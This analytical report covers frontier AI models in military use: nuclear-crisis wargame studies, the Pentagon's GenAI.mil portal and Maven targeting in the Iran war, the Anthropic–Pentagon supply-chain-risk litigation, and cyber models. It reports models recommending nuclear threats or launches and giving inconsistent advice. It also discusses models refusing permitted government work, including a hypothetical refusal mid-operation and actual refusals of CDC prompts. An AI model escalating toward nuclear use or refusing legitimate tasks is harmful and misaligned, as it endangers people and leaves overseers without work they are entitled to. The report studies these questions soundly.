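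Much smaller changes can also matter. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to do all its reasoning in English, in a game already in English, the model's launch rate rose from 40% to 93% in the scenario where its country was certain to win. When Touchent told it to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons contains memories of their victims that English writing mostly lacks. This is plausible, but most of the models showed no such effect, and nobody can inspect their training data to check.

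Jensen and colleagues found that the models' recommendations also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when North Korea was asking, compared with 10% when the United States was. They avoid calling this bias because countries have different nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited. Adding sentences to the prompt about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

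### Why this matters for governments that take advice from models

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence such a decision by summarising the intelligence or drafting the options that a minister sees. Armed forces already use models in planning, so how models answer questions about a crisis matters in practice even if no model ever gives an order.

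Inconsistency is perhaps the most immediate problem. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs of the same prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time it is asked. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once. Two departments could ask the same model the same question and bring opposite advice to a meeting, each believing it had the model's settled answer.

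Consistency wouldn't be enough, however, because Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often. A government would need to test an adviser under the conditions of its intended use, including the deadlines that real crises usually have. Payne's results suggest that a model can be cautious in an open-ended test and much less so when time is running out.

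These experiments are a poor basis for predicting real decisions. Models that governments use have different instructions and access to secret documents and software tools, any of which might change their answers. The experimenters also limited what the models could say. Touchent presented the strike as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. An official who asked directly might also get a refusal. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions, 14 of 24 answers about arms control did so, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Since real arms-control agreements nearly always have conditions, the original choice between cooperating and refusing probably made the models look less likely to support agreements than they are. Companies have since released more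 capable models than the ones tested.

Above all, officials can ignore a model's advice. They might treat its suggestion of a nuclear threat as a reason to distrust it, or a confident, well-written memo might make the threat seem normal. Neither kind of simulation has measured how officials respond to such advice. Researchers would have to put groups of officials through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions, and Jensen and colleagues call for research along these lines. If 30% of groups chose an aggressive response without advice and 50% did with it, researchers would need about 93 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual standard of significance, because a group that decides together counts as one observation. RAND's reports on single scenarios have each covered between three and ten sessions.

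## How armed forces use frontier models

More than half of the Pentagon's three million personnel have used a frontier model at work, mostly for paperwork. Far fewer, about 100,000, have access to Maven Smart System, the software that helped the United States choose and strike targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Language models are one part of the system. Public evidence on the office work is fairly good, but it is hard to establish what a language model contributed to any particular strike.

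### From a contract to a soldier's screen

A commercial model reaches a soldier or analyst in several steps. The Pentagon signs a contract with the developer, or with another company that offers the model inside its own software. The developer usually prepares a government version, which security officials test and approve for a certain level of secrecy. A cloud provider runs it on computers cleared for the same level. Engineers then connect it to the documents, maps and intelligence its users need.

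Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model to become available on classified networks. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the data company Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer Claude there through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Maven.

A model approved for one network needs separate approval for a more secret one. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes a special version of Google's Gemini cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. Officials also plan to put frontier models on the secret and top-secret networks and into the even more restricted Special Access Programs.

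Getting a model approved for military use can be slow. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its model would join the Pentagon's AI portal. The model arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A source close to Palantir says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that replacing one model with another is much easier once a system has its approvals. But the replacement needs its own approvals, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

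### The order to become "AI-first"

The Department of War (2026) tried to end such delays with an AI strategy memorandum, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Any office that refuses to give data to the Pentagon's digital and AI office must explain why within seven days, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, a demand that led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

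The memorandum launches seven "Pace-Setting Projects". They include new ways of fighting with AI, agents that help commanders manage battles, AI-enabled simulations, and a plan to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Two others would bring models and agents into office work.

To be "AI-first" in Hegseth's sense, a unit must rebuild each routine as it would have designed it with today's AI, rather than just add AI to the existing routine. For example, a headquarters that produces a daily intelligence summary could have a model write the first draft. An AI-first headquarters might instead abolish the summary and let officers question a model directly. This would be faster, but nobody would edit the answers before an officer acted on them.

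Hegseth repeatedly calls military AI a race, meaning a race to adopt it. The memorandum does not mention superintelligence. It is good evidence that the Pentagon is adopting frontier models and sees itself as competing, but not that the Pentagon is trying to build superintelligence first.

Hegseth claims in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no evidence for this. Alignment is how reliably an AI does what people intend. The claim is plausible for a tool that drafts routine letters, but much less so for one that helps choose targets.

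### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a web portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

The portal has grown quickly. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that 80,000 people there were using AI in December and that the portal had 1.5 million users by June (DefenseScoop, 2026). In late September another official, James Mazol, put the total at 1.7 million, about half a million of whom use AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). That same week, a senior official gave a higher figure of more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).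 Mazol's total may have been out of date, since Fortune (2026) had already reported 1.7 million at the start of the month. Even so, two million users in a week would mean that nearly everyone with an account had logged in. Hegseth's memorandum ties future funding to measures that include usage, so officials have a reason to prefer the larger number.

The work is mostly administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that staff had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through the portal (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Some search federal law to help answer legislative requirements, and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could have much worse consequences than a mistake in routine paperwork.

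One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could do as much in twenty minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or build agents. Since the Pentagon counts many agents, the official may have meant agents that can act in other programs. Another official was more enthusiastic and refuses to look at any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once.

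Early users also worried that commercial models might learn from whatever they typed in. The Special Operations Association of America's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* quotes a reply from Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, who thought the portal probably improved security because some staff had been using AI on their home computers. Stanley said in September that the shortage of computing power "scares me", and wanted models no larger than each task required. This will be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to give everyone the latest models.

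### What a language model adds to Maven

Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir took over. The software now combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

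In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an image-recognition model draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, and the software compares the distance, fuel and time to strike for each aircraft or other weapon that could hit it. The user then orders an attack and watches the result. None of these steps requires a language model, and much of this technology predates Claude.

Language models let users query this data in ordinary English. They can summarise documents, look for patterns among thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold speedup from image recognition. Together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but these figures are the official's estimate rather than a published measurement.

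*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of Maven users doubled between January and September. Maven has also spread beyond targeting. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes a wider licence for the Marines that began in October.

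### Reports from the war with Iran

American officials have spoken openly about Maven's part in the American and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Stanley credited the software with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said it helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. Officials have said much less about Claude, so accounts of its role depend mainly on unnamed sources.

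The Guardian's *US military reportedly used Claude in Iran strikes despite Trump’s ban* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that commanders had used Claude for intelligence, to help select targets and to simulate battles. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted by The News International, cites three people familiar with Maven who said the software was helping to find and rank targets in real time. Two of them said that most parts of the military used Claude with Maven daily. The Decoder, also citing the Post, adds that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets and gave their coordinates. "The system" could mean Claude, Maven's older software or the two together.

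Other accounts describe a smaller role for Claude. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helps Maven's other components work together and does not recommend targets. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) says it scans and summarises documents. Kahn compares it to a chatbot that sits on top of existing software and has no connection to weapons.

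The best official evidence comes from a Pentagon spokesperson, who told Breaking Defense that Maven can summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. Both capabilities are fairly well documented, though not their use in any particular operation. There is less evidence for the use of frontier models in simulation. Ender's Foundry, one of Hegseth's seven projects, is building AI-enabled simulations, but its public descriptions do not mention frontier models.

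The larger and smaller accounts of Claude's role may differ less than they seem to. Suppose a planner asks Claude to find mentions of missile stores in 400 intelligence reports, and it lists three sites. Claude has only summarised documents, but it has also influenced which sites the planner will consider attacking and which the planner will overlook.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts are higher. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, but a fence had separated the two since at least 2016. Many people immediately blamed AI.

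In March Albergotti's sources blamed people instead. They said the base would have come from a target list that analysts had built over many years, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might well have caught the mistake. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts.

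In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had found several causes of the strike on an Iranian primary school, including excessive reliance on AI. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of these reports, American analysts noticed the building's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main military database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

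The July and September reports are hard to reconcile, because in one the staff ignored alerts and in the other they waited for alerts that never came, though both could be true of different people. If the reports are right, people made the original mistake, and some of their colleagues then trusted software to catch it. The reports are serious evidence of overreliance on Maven, but we can learn little from them about frontier models, since none of them blames Claude.

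### NATO, France and Israel

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, about six months after setting out what it needed. It therefore depends on the same American supplier as the Pentagon. In 2021 the alliance adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness and human accountability, but it leaves its members to enforce them.

France's defence ministry announced a framework agreement in January 2026 that gives the armed forces access to models from the Paris company Mistral, running on French infrastructure. Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones, but no foreign government or company can easily cut France off from them. French ministers have said since 2019 that they will not let a fully autonomous machine decide whom to kill.

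Israel also uses American technology. Five people told the Washington Post that both the Israeli and American armed forces were using Maven against Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Inquirer also gives a count of 3,400 targets for Israel by 11 March, compared with 5,500 for the United States. Israel had earlier used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, the Associated Press reported in 2025. Later that year, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft did so under its terms of service, which would have been harder if the supplier had been Israeli and the contract had allowed any lawful use.

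The legal limits also differ by country. France and most other NATO members belong to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires governments to review the legality of new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined it, although the Pentagon conducts reviews under its own rules. It is unclear whether a chatbot that summarises intelligence would count as a weapon under the protocol. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. In all these countries, the main limit is the general law of war, which binds whoever orders a strike.

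### Speed and its costs

The strongest evidence for adoption comes from exercises. In 2023 and 2024 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely considered the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Better tools could give them more time to think about each target.

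In Iran, however, commanders used at least some of the extra capacity to strike more targets. The United States hit over 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If checking a target against recent images takes half an hour, checking 1,000 takes 500 hours. A cell of 20 people couldn't finish that in a day, even working around the clock. Hiring more checkers would give up part of the saving that made AI attractive. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, warned after the Minab strike that people might rely too much on the machines and cut short their own review.

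Officials also argue that the United States must not fall behind. Stanley called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong response to calls for slower AI development, and told Congress that China had spent an estimated $150–300 billion on energy and computing for AI. This spending estimate doesn't measure how well China's armed forces use AI, and Hegseth claims in his memorandum that the United States is ahead. The argument is stronger for American allies, who may struggle to fight alongside US forces if they can't share the same data.

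Dependence on suppliers is a more practical concern. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and in September he said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other companies. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying the change had no effect on operations. Kahn had warned that the danger of overreliance would rise temporarily, because users would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

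The Pentagon can apparently replace a model within months, but replacing Palantir would be much harder. Every American regional command uses Palantir's Maven software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and it has absorbed several systems that might have served as a fallback. Hegseth ordered that AI systems have parts that other companies can replace without the main contractor's help, but nobody has publicly tested whether Maven meets that standard.

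### What outsiders can't check

The Pentagon has not published the questions that military users ask models or the answers they get. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex with further projects. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted to see the Minab investigation. It was still unpublished in late October, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

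Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, Defense One reports, but outsiders can't tell how much thought goes into each selection. The Pentagon has announced how many targets it struck but not how many it rejected, which would help show whether people are checking the software's suggestions. If they reject one in five, they probably are, but a rate of one in 5,000 would mean either that the software is extraordinarily accurate or that they have stopped checking.

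## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Two courts have since reached opposite rulings on whether this was legal. The dispute is the best evidence available of what the American government can do to an AI company that rejects its terms.

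### Two limits on Claude

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* is the fullest account of the dispute. Relations were good at first. Claude became the first frontier model on classified networks in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

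Military users had Claude Gov, a version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without human intervention. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what military users typed and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

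In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude, or "all lawful purposes" in other statements. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

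Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. But a source told Axios that the Pentagon's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data, including location, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers (*Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*). Both accounts can be true if the Pentagon counts only illegal spying as mass surveillance. An agency can often buy data that it would need a warrant to collect itself. No agency has the staff to read such records on millions of people, but a model could turn them into a profile of each person.

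### The ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The designation implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, while using the Act implied that it was too important to do without. This contradiction may not matter in a negotiation, but it later hurt the government in Lin's court.

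Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

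The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March, and Michael emailed Amodei the same day that they were "very close" to a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) quotes a notice to Congress in which Hegseth cited officials who thought Anthropic's restrictions were themselves a security risk.

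Contractors had to guess what the ban covered. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed Martin promised to follow the government's direction and find other models. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

### OpenAI's agreement and the move to other suppliers

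Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply ChatGPT for classified work. It said it, too, had sought protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It soon had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The memo leaked, and he apologised for it.

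The Pentagon had therefore punished Anthropic over two limits and, on the same day, made a deal with OpenAI, which claimed similar ones. This may be because OpenAI's limits were weaker. If they ruled out only illegal surveillance, for example, the Pentagon could still have ChatGPT analyse location data bought from a broker, and Axios could not establish whether the Pentagon had insisted on this. Or Hegseth may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier arguing about them in public. OpenAI's safeguards might even give it more control than Anthropic had. Axios reported that OpenAI had technical protections to enforce its limits. Software can block a request, whereas a contract only lets a company complain after it learns of a breach.

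When the dispute broke out, Claude was the only model used on the military's classified systems, and one defence official told Axios that removing it would be a "huge pain in the ass". Elon Musk's xAI had recently agreed to provide Grok for classified work, though Axios' sources doubted it could fully replace Claude. The Pentagon also sped up talks about moving ChatGPT and Google's Gemini from unclassified to classified networks.

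The removal order gave the Pentagon until 1 September to stop using Claude. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, went on using Anthropic's models. Since OpenAI and xAI had agreed to supply models for classified systems before Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon could probably have solved most of the problem by changing suppliers. But ending its own contract would not have removed Claude from the products of other contractors such as Palantir, and the government later gave this as a reason for the designation.

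### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth based the designations on two laws, and Congress sent challenges under them to different courts. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the defence secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under this law in the federal district court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott. The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenges the designation under a section of that act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

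| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Interim ruling | Blocked the government's actions, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

The 2010 law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, plant harmful functions in it or otherwise "subvert" it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, such as hidden malicious code, but not a supplier's open insistence on its contract terms.

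The government's evidence also changed as the case went on. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests every new version first. The government did not dispute this, but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

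Lin found that the Pentagon had also broken its own rules. The rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth was also required to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not. Lin also held that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael, in his memo, had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" against it.

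The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk under the 2018 law (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, not because of what the company said.

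Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026). Republican presidents appointed judges on both sides. George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. Joe Biden appointed Lin.

### Why the courts disagreed

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a risk. Suppose Claude is helping to coordinate a defence against incoming missiles, mistakes the task for autonomous warfare and refuses to continue. The defence fails, though nobody at Anthropic sabotaged it. On Lin's reading of the 2010 law, this is not a supply-chain risk because no adversary caused it. The D.C. Circuit was applying a law that mentions "any person", and its majority worried about such failures whatever the supplier's motives. At the hearing, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government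 wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The worry is reasonable, because the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. But all frontier models sometimes refuse or misunderstand a request, so unpredictability alone would also be a reason to exclude OpenAI. The Pentagon can single out Anthropic only if it is also entitled to act on its distrust of the company. The majority gave Hegseth wide latitude to make that judgement, while Lin wanted some evidence that Anthropic might do harm.

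Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind. This criticism of the majority's method is fair, but the 2018 law is broader than the 2010 law, so a judge could accept Lin's reading of the 2010 law without rejecting the majority's reading of the 2018 law.

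The courts also weighed the war with Iran differently. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation. It set the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, in a passage quoted in full in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin accepted that national security deserves deference, but saw no sign that the case was urgent, because the Pentagon had used Claude under the same restrictions for two years and kept negotiating after the designation.

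The record partly supports each court on retaliation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, which suggests that its refusal mattered more than its opinions. But its restrictions were just as old, and Hegseth didn't threaten the designation until after newspapers had reported the dispute. Lin was also ruling on Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott, which are much harder to explain as precautions than a ban on Claude in military systems. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott.

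Both rulings can therefore stand at once. Together they leave roughly the arrangement that the trade publication MeriTalk described after the interim rulings in April: Anthropic cannot work for the Pentagon, but other agencies may use Claude, and so may defence contractors for non-Pentagon work.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that the law requires.

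A week later, 17 former officials filed a brief in support, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). They include Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisors, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They call the Pentagon's procedure a "sham process" because officials announced the punishment on social media before producing any formal reasons for it. They also complain that the Pentagon has never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance or how it could do so lawfully.

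The former officials warn that no other court can revisit the ruling, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over these cases. That is true of other appeals courts, but the Supreme Court could still take the case. The group calls itself bipartisan, although its three best-known members all served Democratic presidents.

The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

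### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Unlike Amodei, elected officials answer to voters for how the armed forces fight. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The Pentagon also says that autonomous weapons and mass surveillance involve many borderline cases, and that it can't negotiate each one with a supplier. Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. An officer with four minutes to stop a missile doesn't have time to make that call. If five suppliers each had their own rules, what a unit could do in battle might depend on which model it was using.

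Amodei answers that the limits cover broad areas of use and give Anthropic no say in operations. A supplier also usually knows better than its customers where its product fails. An aircraft maker may refuse to certify a transport plane for aerobatics, even if the customer is an air force and the manoeuvre is legal. Anthropic's case on surveillance is different because Claude might do it very well, so the company argues instead that some lawful uses are still illegitimate. The government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress may take years to catch up with a new technology. More reliable models may weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but will probably strengthen the objection to surveillance.

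These positions conflict less than they appear to. The government can decide which uses are lawful, the company can decide what it sells, and they can stop doing business if they can't agree. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to switch. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in critical military systems while reserving control over how the military lawfully uses them.

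This is a good argument for removing Claude from military systems, including those that contractors build, but not for stopping the boot maker from using Claude. Parting ways is also harder when only one supplier is good enough or has clearance, as was nearly the case in February 2026. A contractual limit then comes closer to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

### What the government can do to an AI company

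The designation led more than a hundred companies to contact Anthropic with doubts about doing business with it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. But more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week of the designation. The government told Lin that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but she gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Because of the injunction, nobody knows how much damage the full boycott would have done.

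Anthropic could refuse because it had plenty of other customers. A start-up that sold only to the military might have given in immediately. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and a firm on better terms with the White House might have kept the same limits without any trouble. The case also doesn't show how many other companies softened their terms out of fear. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, but the best evidence would be AI contracts from before and after the designation, and most of those are secret.

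Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, but did not do so. This would be a greater power than excluding the company. The Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president make companies fill defence orders before others. It works best when a factory already makes what the government needs. Anthropic was willing to sell Claude, but only with its two limits, and no court has decided whether the Act can force a company to sell on terms it has never offered. If Claude's training made it refuse certain tasks, removing the limits from the contract would not be enough, and the government might have to order Anthropic to train a different model.

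Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the leading laboratories to join a national superintelligence project more or less voluntarily. Hegseth's threat suggests that an administration might not wait for them to agree. The Act might get the government a copy of an existing model, but it would still need researchers who could resign rather than build the next one.

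## Frontier models in intelligence and cyber work

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than two months after the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic would not release it to the public. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret networks, was soon using it.

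Intelligence agencies also have more routine uses for frontier models. Defense One (2026) reported in September that David Imbordino, who runs cybersecurity at the NSA, expects analysts to use them to evaluate scattered pieces of information "much more quickly". That work can now take days or weeks. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said the agency often used to take three years or more to buy and approve new technology, which was out of date by the time it arrived. He wants to complete most purchases within six months. All this resembles the Pentagon's office work and would probably have caused little alarm on its own.

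### One skill, two uses

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner didn't intend. People have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, so a company can't make a model much better at protecting software without also making it more useful to attackers. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026), in a summary of a presidential order on AI security, describes models that can find unknown flaws, produce working attacks and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help.

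Who benefits depends largely on who gets the model first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a new model can find 80 of them. If the program's owner uses the model first and repairs all 80, an attacker who later gets the same model will find almost nothing, because the model will miss the same 20. If the attacker gets it first, all 80 are open to attack. This is the argument for giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The argument is weaker against an attacker with a different model, which might find most of the remaining 20.

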